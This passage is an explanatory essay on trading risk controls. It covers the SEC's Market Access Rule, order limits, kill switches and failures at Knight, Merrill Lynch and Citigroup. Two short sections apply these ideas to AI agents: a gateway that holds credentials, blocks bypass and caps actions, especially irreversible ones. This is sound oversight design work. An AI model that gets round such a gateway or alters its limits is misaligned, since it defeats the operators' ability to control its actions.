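The SEC may soon have to rewrite this exception. On June 11, 2026, it voted to propose abolishing Rule 611, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). The exception refers to Rule 611 by number, and Morrison Foerster (2026) lists the Market Access Rule among the rules the SEC would amend to match. A broker's duties on thresholds and mistaken orders don't depend on Rule 611, so the amendment seems unlikely to affect them. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported in October that proposed changes to Regulation NMS, the wider set of rules that includes Rule 611, could come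 in early 2027. The only other recent step on the Market Access Rule was a routine request in 2025, when the SEC asked the Office of Management and Budget to extend its approval of the rule's paperwork.

### Delay, cost and duplicated checks

Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim. The objections were about who would pay for it and how broadly it should apply.

Speed mattered most to small trading firms. One commenter predicted that the extra delay would make some firms' algorithms useless and end their business. The SEC didn't really dispute this; it expected slower orders, higher trading costs and possibly fewer small brokers, but judged that safer markets justified these effects. It also pointed out that customers could not get a faster, unfiltered route by changing brokers, because no broker could offer one any more. That answer is incomplete, because a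 large firm can join an exchange itself and build a very fast check, while a small one has to accept whatever delay its broker adds. The delay can be short, though, and in 2023 NYSE estimated the delay from its own checks at under a microsecond.

The dispute over cost depended on how many brokers already had decent controls. The SEC estimated that an average firm would spend about $83,000 to set up its controls and procedures and $82,000 a year to run them, or roughly $114 million and $113 million for the whole industry. Three commenters put the technology alone at between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most firms needed only small changes. It estimated that 5% of firms would build a system from scratch for about $270,000 each, and the other 95% would upgrade an existing one for about $40,000 each.

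That 95% was generous. Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they already satisfied the rule, and compliance looks cheap for a firm in that position only because it hasn't yet discovered what it lacks. Even so, Knight lost about four times as much in one morning as the SEC estimated the whole industry would spend to set up the controls. The comparison is much less favorable to the rule on the critics' figures. If each of the 1,375 firms paid $1 million a year, the annual total would be about $1.4 billion, although many small firms would surely have paid less.

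Several commenters feared that every broker in a chain would have to repeat the same checks. The SEC answered that the rule applies only to the broker with market access and does not require several layers of checks on one order.

Others wanted the exchanges to do the checking, since an exchange could treat all orders alike. The SEC kept the responsibility with brokers but allowed exchanges to add their own checks. It gave little reason for this beyond the broker's legal responsibility for its trades. A good reason is that an exchange can't count trading that happens elsewhere.

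The Chicago Board Options Exchange accepted that naked access was dangerous but questioned why the SEC needed to regulate other kinds of access as well. The SEC replied that software faults and typing errors can happen whenever a broker sends orders, including orders for itself. Knight's disastrous orders supported the SEC's argument within two years. They went through the firm's own router, so a rule limited to naked access would not have applied to them.

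### A gateway for AI agents

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the broker is a gateway that holds the credentials. The agent never has the key to the bank account or the database. It sends a request to the gateway, which either refuses it or uses the key to carry it out, and there must be no other route to either. An agent with its own copy of the key has naked access, because it can skip the gateway's checks. The agent must also be unable to change the gateway's code or limits, and by the SEC's reasoning about customers, it shouldn't have built the gateway either. The gateway belongs after the last component that can add or repeat an action. If the agent passes work to other agents, or a program automatically retries failed payments, the gateway should check every resulting action, including each retry, as well as the original request.

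## How to set the limits

The Market Access Rule requires brokers to have thresholds but lets them choose the figures. Merrill Lynch, a large US broker-dealer, checked orders automatically, but in one stock it allowed single orders of up to 63 times the daily trading volume. A limit that high stops almost no orders, while one that is too low blocks genuine trades all day, and staff get used to letting blocked orders through.

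### What each type of limit catches

Firms run several limits on the same order, because each one misses errors that another would catch.

| Limit | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | A trader offers shares at $1 instead of $100 | The price is right but the order is 100 times too big |
| Order size | A trader types 500,000 shares instead of 5,000 | A faulty router sends 100 shares at a time, thousands of times |
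| Order value | A trader enters a dollar amount as a number of shares | A cheap order is enormous for a stock that hardly trades |
| Duplicate check | Software resends an order after a lost reply | Each repeat differs slightly in size or price |
| Message rate | A loop sends hundreds of orders a second | A loop sends one wrong order a minute |
| Repeated execution | A strategy buys, then buys again, with no end | A single huge order trades once |
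| Cumulative exposure | Small orders add up to a large position | A wrong order fits within the room that remains |

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have most of these limits. Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires price collars, maximum order values and sizes, message limits and a throttle on repeated executions. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

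A price collar compares an order's limit price, the worst price the trader will accept, with a reference such as the latest market price. A faulty program's own trading can move that reference, so the EU regulation requires collars that work over a period of time as well as on each order. A market order has no limit price, so the firm needs another way to stop it from trading at an absurd price.

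Each security needs its own limit on order size. An order for 50,000 shares is ordinary in a stock that trades 50 million a day, but it is most of the daily volume in one that trades 79,000. Some firms therefore add a limit set as a percentage of average daily volume. If nobody has set a limit for a security, FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) recommends that the system refuse every order in it. This seems right, since a missing limit usually means that someone forgot to set one.

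Order value depends on a price, which may be missing or wrong. FIA recommends checking incoming market data and blocking orders while staff investigate anything odd. Citigroup's London software did neither in 2022, and a missing price helped hide a very large mistake.

A duplicate check would have limited an earlier accident at the same firm, but it had been disabled. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff turned off some checks in its router because another system already performed them. A software bug also disabled the duplicate check and checks on volume and price, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the UK's banks and largest investment firms. That May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single customer order. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup stopped the router by 14:45,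 after 1,066,493 orders. Citigroup's monitoring staff had received no alert because the disabled checks didn't produce any.

FIA advises that a throttle on messages should never refuse a cancellation. A firm whose software is flooding the market needs to withdraw its orders, and blocking cancellations would keep them open. The EU regulation, however, counts cancellations as messages, along with new and changed orders. A firm could satisfy both the advice and the regulation by refusing new orders early enough to leave room for cancellations.

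The throttle on repeated executions counts completed trades instead of messages. After a set number, it disables the strategy until an authorised person turns it back on. FIA would leave the number to the trading firm, because the right number depends heavily on the strategy. A market maker may buy and sell the same stock hundreds of times an hour, while there is little reason for a program that rebalances a pension fund to repeat a trade.

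### Counting orders before they trade

Exposure includes open orders as well as completed trades, and with a fast program the difference is large. Suppose a program has a limit of $1 million and sends 100 orders a second, each for $50,000. The exchange fills them at once, but its reports take half a second to reach the firm's count. If the count includes only completed trades, it reaches $1 million after 0.7 seconds, when the 20th report arrives. By then the program has sent 70 orders, worth $3.5 million. If the count includes each order as it leaves, the check blocks the 21st order.

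The gap is far wider when orders wait unfilled at the exchange. If their prices are slightly away from the market, the program could send 360,000 orders in an hour, worth $18 billion in total, while a count of completed trades stayed at zero. One move in the market could then fill them all. The EU regulation and the Market Access Rule both require firms to count every order against their limits as soon as they send it.

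A limit on open orders shouldn't let buy and sell orders cancel each other out. A firm with $800,000 of open orders to buy a stock and $800,000 to sell it has a net total of zero. If the price drops, the buy orders may fill while the sell orders don't, leaving the firm with $800,000 of a falling stock. A careful check calculates the position if every buy order fills and the position if every sell order fills, and applies the limit to the larger.

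An order should also stay in the count until the exchange confirms that it is no longer open, because it may trade while a cancellation request is on its way. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, lists lost connections among the causes of disruption in electronic trading. When a connection is lost, the firm's orders may remain at the exchange even though the firm can no longer see them.

Even a well-built position count can be incomplete because, as FIA points out, a firm trading through several channels may not know its exact positions at the start of the day. FIA therefore treats a cap on the day's position as a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading and wants firms to check their credit exposure separately after trades.

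### A bound on the loss

If a firm relies on monitoring alone, its loss is:

loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

A program that loses $1 million a minute will lose $10 million if staff take four minutes to notice, five to decide and one to act. If it loses money twice as fast, the same delay will result in a $20 million loss.

A check in the path of the orders can enforce a cap on the value the firm commits, however fast the program runs. Let C be the cap and E the value already committed, including both completed trades and open orders. E starts at zero. When an order of value v arrives, the check accepts it only if E + v is no more than C, and then adds v to E before processing the next order, so no accepted order can take E above C.

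The loss is then at most C multiplied by the fraction by which prices move against the firm. With a $10 million cap and a 5% move, that is $500,000. The loss on purchases can't exceed C, because a share price can't fall below zero, but losses on short sales have no limit. Wizzard Software's price quadrupled during Knight's accident, and anyone who had sold it short beforehand would have faced a loss of three times the original commitment.

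The proof also assumes that E never goes down. Many limits free up room when a firm sells what it has bought, so a program can keep buying and selling. Under a $1 million cap, a program that buys $1 million of stock and sells it for 0.1% less loses $1,000, and its position returns to zero. After 500 rounds, it has lost $500,000 without breaking the limit. A limit on gross credit, like NYSE's, prevents this.

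All of this works only if the cap can block orders. Knight's $2 million account limit was not connected to its router, so the first formula still applied to the firm.

### Loose limits and false stops

A lower cap reduces the maximum loss but also stops more genuine trades. To compare these costs, take a hypothetical firm that sends 1,000 genuine orders a day, 250 days a year. On a typical day, ten orders exceed $1 million and one exceeds $5 million. Every ten days, one exceeds $25 million. Each false stop costs $200 in delay and staff time. Once a year, somebody makes a serious mistake. In the worst case, the mistaken order is just small enough to pass the limit, and the firm loses 5% of the order's value.

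| Limit per order | False stops a year | Cost of false stops | Cost of the mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2,500 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| $5 million | 250 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| $25 million | 25 | $5,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,255,000 |

The middle limit is the cheapest here, but that depends on how quickly staff can deal with a false stop. If each false stop costs $20 instead of $200, the $1 million limit becomes the cheapest, at $100,000 a year in total. A firm that can review blocked orders quickly can therefore set tighter limits, as long as the reviewers still read what they approve.

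The table probably understates the cost of the loosest limit. Large orders push prices further than small ones, so a mistaken $25 million order is likely to cost more than 5% of its value. The table also leaves out losses to others in the market, which the firm has less reason to care about.

### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Merrill had the kinds of controls that the Market Access Rule requires, but the SEC found it had set the limits too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed 5 million shares in a single order, or about 63 days of trading volume.

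SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* summarises the SEC's order. Merrill had four hard blocks on trading orders, covering the number of shares, value, price and duplicates. In July 2011, most orders from its institutional business were limited to $250 million in value and to a maximum of between 5 million and 25 million shares. Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the thresholds.

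The mistaken orders that got through were far below these figures. In April 2013, Merrill used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a software company, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. That order was less than a tenth of the lowest share limit. In September 2012, a trader sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco International to the market all at once, although the customer wanted them bought over the course of the day, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. Even a well-set limit on the customer's whole order can't catch that kind of mistake, so the firm also needs a limit on how much it sends to the market at one time.

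In the worst case, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum with less than a minute left in the trading day on May 17, 2013. Part of the order seemed to be stuck, so the trader sent another for 150,000 shares with instructions to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent, according to ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), and the exchanges cancelled every trade at or below $87.56. At the starting price, the two orders totaled just under $50 million, a fifth of what Merrill's institutional business allowed for a single order.

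Merrill had plenty of evidence that its limits were too loose. Between July 2011 and October 2014, it asked the exchanges more than 200 times to cancel trades as clearly erroneous. It also reviewed its controls periodically, but it only confirmed that they worked as expected and never considered whether the thresholds were low enough to be useful.

After the SEC began investigating, Merrill reduced some of its 25-million-share limits to 50,000. If the business could run with the lower limit, the higher one had prevented very few false stops. The exchanges' criticism was slightly narrower. They objected to high size and value limits "without additional erroneous order controls in place". A high size limit does less harm when a good price check is also in place, but some of Merrill's desks had no such check when the rule took effect.

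Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million and the exchanges $3 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London broker-dealer had tighter limits than Merrill in some places and none in others. On May 2, 2022, a UK public holiday, one of its traders wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a customer's trade. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of orders in 349 stocks totaling $444 billion.

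The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, traces the basket through the firm's systems. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which was normally the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The screen therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

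At 08:56, a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them. The blocks applied to any stock in the basket that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, and they removed 58 orders worth $248 billion.

The other 646 were soft warnings. One of them, which had a $100 million threshold for the value of the whole basket, might have alerted the trader. But it was at the bottom of the list, and because the software had no price, it showed only a message that the basket's value could not be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest of the list. A final window correctly showed the remaining basket's value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

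| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data or closed markets stopped them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| The algorithm's controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
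| They had traded, mostly in part | 283 | $1.4 billion |

In its press release, the FCA credits Citigroup's controls with blocking $255 billion. That includes the $7 billion that failed because of missing data and closed markets, so the preset limits on size and value blocked only $248 billion.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion instead of $189 billion partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread each order over the day in proportion to normal trading volume. It had sold less than 1% of the total when the trader cancelled. Limits on the rate of messages also helped, triggering 234 suspension alerts according to the PRA. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

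The loss was $48 million, and the times in the FCA's notice fit the monitoring formula fairly well. Selling began at 08:56:40. The trader noticed something wrong at 09:07, while checking a risk screen for another reason, and needed until 09:10:30 to find the mistake and cancel the orders. If the loss had built up evenly, about $36 million of it would have come before anyone noticed and about $12 million while the trader was working out what to do and cancelling. (It almost certainly didn't build up evenly, but the split gives an idea of where the time went.)

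Staff assigned to monitor the trading did no better. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It was busy answering customers' questions about why the market had fallen. Another team received only eight of the 234 suspension alerts because its software filtered out the rest. That team e-mailed a warning at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

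Either of two hard blocks would have prevented the whole accident, and Citigroup already used both elsewhere. Its New York desk had blocked baskets above a set value since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. In London, Citigroup blocked orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume if they went straight to the market, but not if they went through the algorithm. A limit on each stock can't replace a limit on the basket. After the accident, Citigroup cut its limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million, but a basket of 349 stocks could still reach $87 billion within that limit.

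Citigroup also added the $4 billion basket limit in London. That is nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade, so a mistaken $3 billion basket would still pass. But a much lower limit might have interfered with legitimate trades, because the customer's trade that morning was worth about $1 billion.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

### When a warning is enough

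A soft warning is useful for orders that are unusual but often genuine, and a hard block for orders that are almost never right. At Citigroup, an order in one stock produced a warning at $50 million and a block only at $2 billion, so the firm relied on a person's judgment for everything in between. For the basket as a whole, it had a warning at $100 million and no block.

People stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. In November 2020, another Citigroup trader closed a warning that turned out to matter, and explained that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft warnings.

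Better design would have helped. One line with the total value would have been harder to miss than 711 lines about individual stocks. The software could also have required the trader to retype the basket's value and blocked the order if the entry didn't match its own figure. Anyone expecting to sell $58 million would have typed 58 million, which would not have matched. But a warning still works only if someone pays attention to it, and at Citigroup the right number was on the screen when the trader clicked "OK".

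Regulators have since become firmer about this. The May 2022 crash prompted a review of checks on orders, which found firms' practices "often divergent and not always robust". The EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, then published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft ones as strongly recommended, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

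### Raising a limit during the day

If a hard block stops a trade that the firm still wants to make, the EU regulation lets the firm override the block, but only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it.

Approving a single order over the limit is much safer than raising the limit. Suppose a customer has used $9.9 million of a $10 million limit and wants to place a $500,000 order. If the firm approves only that order, the old limit still applies to the next one. If it raises the limit to $15 million, a program that goes wrong an hour later can spend another $4.6 million.

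A raised limit also tends to stay raised. Citigroup's algorithm suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the firm raised that limit to 15%. Nobody reviewed it until after the accident more than two years later. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that the 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold. An expiry date on the increase would have restored the lower limit automatically.

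Traders have a reason to want higher limits, so FIA recommends that authorised staff independent of trading manage them whenever possible. At Citigroup, traders in equity derivatives changed one value limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the committee approval that the firm's policy required. They didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, which suggests that most were routine adjustments. But software that lets traders make routine changes without approval would let them make a dangerous one too. A system that blocks every change until a second person approves it doesn't depend on traders knowing the policy.

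ESMA states that firms must timestamp, approve and record all material changes to their algorithms and trading systems, and it gives changed thresholds as an example of a reason to consider retesting. A useful record includes the old and new figures, the reason for the change, who requested and approved it, and when it expires. Someone also has to check the record against the software. An outside review of Citigroup's controls found that the firm had recorded the wrong threshold for one of them and that its annual review had missed the error.

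### Limits for AI agents

An AI agent's gateway can apply similar limits in different units. A cap on value might let an agent that pays invoices commit up to $5,000 a day, including pending payments. For actions without a price, the gateway can cap the number instead, for example at 50 e-mails sent or 200 database records changed. A rate limit of ten actions a minute would give a person some chance of noticing that the agent is stuck in a loop. Agents also need a limit on irreversible actions. A firm that sells shares by mistake can usually buy them back at a cost, but nobody can unsend an e-mail or recover a deleted database that has no backup. The gateway could give such actions a much lower cap, perhaps zero, with a named person approving each exception.

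## Using a kill switch: who decides, what it stops and what remains

A limit blocks an order but leaves the program that sent it running, and the program's earlier orders may still be waiting at an exchange. A kill switch cuts off the program and cancels those orders. Knight had no procedure for cutting off its router during its 45 minutes of unwanted trading, and the exchanges had no agreed way to do it for the firm. Within two months, US regulators, exchanges and trading firms were discussing how to build kill switches. They quickly agreed that the idea was good, but US rules still don't require anyone to use one.

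### From Knight to the exchanges' kill switches

The SEC (2012) called a roundtable on market technology for October 2, two months after Knight's failure. Everyone on the panel about responding to malfunctions supported kill switches, but they disagreed on how to build them, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. SEC Chair Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" switch would be better than a dynamic one. The panelists wanted simplicity, but also several thresholds and time for a firm to explain itself before the switch was triggered.

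The exchanges had already sent the SEC a more definite plan. In the Industry Working Group's *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012), a letter dated September 28, five exchange operators, FINRA and DTCC proposed that each exchange limit every member's "peak net notional exposure". The exchange would calculate this by adding up the dollar values of the firm's net positions in each stock, treating long and short positions alike. If a firm buys 100 shares at $10 and sells 40, it is $600 long. If it also sells short 100 shares of another stock at $5 and buys back 20, it is $400 short in that stock, and its total exposure is $1,000.

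Subtracting Knight's short positions from its long ones gives only about $350 million, which might not have alarmed anyone. Adding them together, as the working group's measure does, gives $6.65 billion.

Under the plan, the exchange would alert the firm as its exposure approached the limit. The firm would find out why and could raise the limit if the trading was genuine. If exposure passed the limit, the exchange would shut the firm's trading session and reopen it only after an authorised person at the firm gave verbal confirmation. The limits would be mandatory for every broker-dealer at the exchange.

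The exchanges built voluntary kill switches. BATS and Direct Edge introduced theirs in November 2012 and the NYSE exchanges in December 2013, according to Citadel's letter to the SEC, *NASDAQ “Kill Switch”* (2014). Nasdaq followed in 2014. In the meantime, NYSE Euronext reported that the stock exchanges had been trying for a year to agree on a common design. The SEC (2015) then approved an optional switch for Nasdaq's options market and received no comment letters about it, so the subject had evidently become routine.

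DTCC's *NSCC Market Risk Controls Industry Report*, which uses 2020 trading figures, again recommends exposure limits at each exchange and argues for making such controls mandatory, an idea others had given up on.

### What the rules require in the US and the EU

The thresholds in the Market Access Rule work as an automatic stop on new orders, but the rule doesn't require a broker to cancel orders already at the exchange or to have a separate kill switch. Using an exchange's kill switch doesn't by itself satisfy the rule. NYSE Regulation reminds members in its *Broker-Dealer Member Annual Compliance Memo* (2026) that the exchange's tools only supplement their own. NYSE confirmed in February 2026 that its kill switch is optional, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

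The CFTC came closer to requiring a kill switch for futures trading. In 2015, it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges to run a prescribed set of controls, including the ability to switch off a trading program, cancel its orders and block new ones. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), commenters opposed the three layers of controls, so the CFTC reduced them to two in 2016. Commenters also opposed detailed rules that treated every firm alike, and a provision that would have let the agency see a firm's source code without a subpoena. In June 2020, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the proposal.

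The dispute over source code had little to do with kill switches, but the majority also rejected the list of prescribed controls. The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the regulation would have locked in a list of controls written in 2015, though futures trading had grown by more than half since then. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, thought that exchanges and firms already had enough reason to protect themselves. An industry survey partly supports him. Markets Media reported that all the futures brokers that responded had a kill switch or some other way to stop orders. But the survey doesn't cover brokers that didn't respond, and Knight had not prepared a way to stop its router, even though its survival was at stake.

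Tarbert's argument is stronger against detailed limits than against a duty on firms to be able to stop. The right limit on message rates may change every few years, but cancelling all of a firm's orders will mean the same thing in 2035 as in 2015.

Instead, the CFTC proposed three principles for futures exchanges, which it adopted in December 2020. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The exchange chooses the controls. During the rulemaking, a CFTC commissioner pointed out in a statement that an existing rule required exchanges to maintain risk controls, so there was little new in the approach.

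The EU requires algorithmic trading firms to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of its regulation for these firms, headed *Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its open orders at every venue it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The European Commission explains in the preamble that a firm can't withdraw orders effectively without this information.

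A firm with several trading systems doesn't have to connect them all to a single kill switch, according to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017). It may use a combination of switches and written procedures, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any chosen part of them. A firm doesn't comply if, for example, six people have to agree before six switches are triggered.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to suspend a member on their own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing firm or the regulator. Venues must also be able to cancel a member's open orders when the member can't do so itself and asks for help, when the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after the venue or the regulator has ordered a suspension.

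| | US securities | US futures | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm or broker | Brokers must block orders beyond preset limits; a kill switch is voluntary | The CFTC withdrew its proposal for required controls | Firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all open orders at once |
| Exchange | Offers a kill switch that members may choose to use | Must control the risks of electronic orders, by means it chooses | Must be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders |

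Article 12 covers cancelling orders but doesn't mention blocking new ones. If a firm follows the article literally, it could cancel every order while the faulty program immediately sends replacements.

### How to stop a program step by step

The first decision is how much to stop. *Emergency Controls*, from the trading software company CQG, describes a screen that CQG built in response to the EU requirement. The user can cancel orders by broker, customer, account, trader, security or algorithm, and can limit the cancellation to buy orders or sell orders. The software then asks the user to confirm.

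A narrow stop does less damage to healthy business, but the user has to know where the fault is. Knight's staff could see bad trades in one account but not which system was making them. In that situation, it is safer to stop everything that might be responsible and then restart parts of it as staff rule them out. Stopping one suspected system at a time leaves the faulty one trading until staff find it.

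The scope also depends on how a firm labels its orders. At its launch, Nasdaq's switch worked only on a whole identifier, so if five trading desks shared one, stopping one desk meant stopping all five. NYSE's sub-identifiers avoid this.

Next, the firm blocks new orders before cancelling the open ones. Citigroup's faulty router in 2021 sent about 600 orders a second. If staff had cancelled everything half a second before blocking the router, about 300 new orders would have been open when the block took effect. The block must still let cancellations through, as the *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* provide.

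Some orders remain after a firm uses a kill switch. Nasdaq doesn't allow certain auction orders to be canceled shortly before the auction, even with its kill switch. For the closing auction in 2014, that period ran from 3:50 to 4:00 p.m., so a firm that stopped its program at 3:55 could still buy shares at 4:00. At NYSE, a firm has to give a separate instruction to cancel auction orders. An ordinary order may also trade before the cancellation reaches the exchange.

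The firm then has to confirm that the stop worked. Nasdaq's notice gives the number of orders it has cancelled and the number of auction orders still open. The firm should compare these with its own records, but if its software is faulty, its records may be too. The working group therefore recommended drop copies, which are reports of a firm's activity that the exchange sends separately from the connection the firm uses for orders. A drop copy would have shown Knight's problem even if Knight's router had miscounted its orders.

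Finally, the firm tells the people affected by the stop. Customers may need to send their orders through another broker, and the clearing firm needs to know about any large positions. Other exchanges would also like to know, since a faulty program may be trading there too. The working group suggested confidential notices between exchanges but left the details open, partly because not every firm belongs to every exchange.

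Exchanges differ on what a firm must do before it can trade again. At Nasdaq, the firm has to explain what triggered the switch and why it is safe to resume, according to the SEC (2014). NYSE's rule requires only the firm's consent and, if the firm has arranged it, the consent of its clearing firm. Nasdaq's version seems better because the firm has to work out an explanation before trading resumes, although the rule doesn't specify when Nasdaq staff may reject a poor one.

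### Automatic triggers and lost connections

A person can trigger a kill switch by hand, or a firm can set the trigger in advance. Nasdaq's switch triggers when the value of a firm's executed trades exceeds the limit the firm has set for the day. The firm receives e-mails when the value reaches 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95% of that limit.

The e-mails are useful when exposure grows slowly. Suppose Knight had set a $100 million limit covering all its trading. At its average rate of about $2.5 million a second, the first e-mail would have gone out after 20 seconds, the last after 38, and the switch would have acted after 40. Nobody investigates a router in 20 seconds. The automatic stop would have done nearly all the work, and it would have kept the positions to roughly $100 million instead of $6.65 billion. (In practice, Knight would have needed a separate, lower limit at each exchange to get the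 same result.)

A trigger based on executed trades misses a program that floods the exchange with orders that aren't executed. The working group also considered triggers based on open orders and on trading volume. A firm can add others, such as a maximum loss, which Knight already used for certain strategies.

Cancellation on disconnect automatically cancels a firm's orders when the exchange loses contact with it. The exchange and the firm's computer regularly send each other short messages to show that the connection still works. If the messages stop for a set time, the exchange treats the connection as lost and cancels the orders sent over it, even if the firm is unable to act. EU venues must include the cancel-on-disconnect command in the tests that members run before they connect a new system.

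Automatically cancelling a firm's orders when its connection to the exchange drops wouldn't have helped Knight, because its connection was working. It also doesn't stop the firm from sending new orders once it reconnects, and a brief network fault can cancel orders the firm may want to keep, such as a sell order placed to limit its losses.

There should also be a way to cancel orders by hand when the usual connection fails, because a kill switch that sends its command through the broken system is of little use. At the roundtable, Jamil Nazarali of Citadel proposed that exchanges provide an independent connection or web page for this purpose, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012).

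### Who should pull it

One speaker at the roundtable called a firm's decision to stop processing orders "commercial". Schapiro disagreed and said it was also about market integrity, as BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) reports. Both have a point, because the firm knows its own business and loses its own money, but it also trades with people who don't know its software is broken.

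Citadel wanted the exchanges to have clear authority to stop a member from trading, and responsibility for doing so. It pointed out that NYSE noticed Knight's errors within a few minutes, but the errors continued for more than half an hour because NYSE had no kill switch. The Wall Street Journal reported that NYSE officials eventually decided to shut Knight off. If so, NYSE had some way to stop the firm but no settled rule about when to do it.

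EU law at least settles that a venue may act without the member's agreement. It doesn't say how sure the venue has to be.

Within a firm, the person best placed to stop a program is often the one watching the market. In 2025, NYSE took away floor brokers' ability to set controls, including the kill switch, when they traded under another member's identifier. Both the brokers and the members asked NYSE to restore it because the brokers see market changes as they happen. In February 2026, NYSE announced that it would restore nearly all of that ability.

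Authority alone doesn't remove the temptation to wait. Let p be the chance that the software is faulty, D the loss from waiting if it is, and F the cost of stopping it if it isn't. Stopping immediately is cheaper on average when

p × D > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (D + F).

For Knight, the costs of a false stop and of a delay can be estimated roughly. The firm's revenue in the third quarter of 2011 comes to about $1 million per hour of trading, so a false stop of one hour for the whole firm would have cost about that much. Waiting five minutes to investigate a real fault cost about $50 million at the average rate of loss. Stopping at once was therefore the better choice if the chance of a fault was above 2%. If the false stop had cost $10 million because it angered customers and some left, the break-even chance would still have been only 17%.

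Knight's staff didn't have these figures that morning, and the loss probably grew more slowly in the first few minutes. But they could see large, unexplained positions building up, and by then the chance of a fault must have been far higher than 17%.

The person who can stop trading has a personal reason to wait. If they stop it unnecessarily, everyone will know who did it and how much business the firm lost, but if they delay, they can truthfully say they were trying to understand the problem. A firm can weaken this incentive by naming the people who may stop trading without permission and promising not to punish them for honest mistakes. It can also choose the trigger in advance, when nobody's job depends on the decision, and have software carry out the stop.

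### Objections to kill switches

Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, worried about automatic switches in particular. The switch is itself software and can fail like any other, so Steinberg preferred a "human discussion" when an exchange noticed unusual trading. David Lauer, the former high-speed trader, took the opposite view and argued that people can't monitor systems this complex. "You need technology monitoring technology," Lauer said in WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*

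Knight's orders kept coming while the firm and NYSE held several discussions. This supports Lauer's position for fast, very large errors. Steinberg's preference makes more sense for trading that is only somewhat unusual, since a phone call can confirm that a customer meant to buy that much. A firm can use both approaches by setting a low threshold that prompts a call and a much higher one that stops trading without a call. A very simple automatic switch is also less likely to have a fault of its own, which is a good argument for Schapiro's blunter tool.

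A false stop can also harm the rest of the market. Steinberg warned that shutting off a large firm could destabilise trading just when everyone wanted stability. The firm's customers can't trade through it, and other traders lose a regular buyer and seller. At NYSE, designated market makers are responsible for keeping trading orderly in particular stocks and for running those stocks' auctions. A market maker that is blocked for breaching a limit can't run an auction that includes its own orders until NYSE reinstates it.

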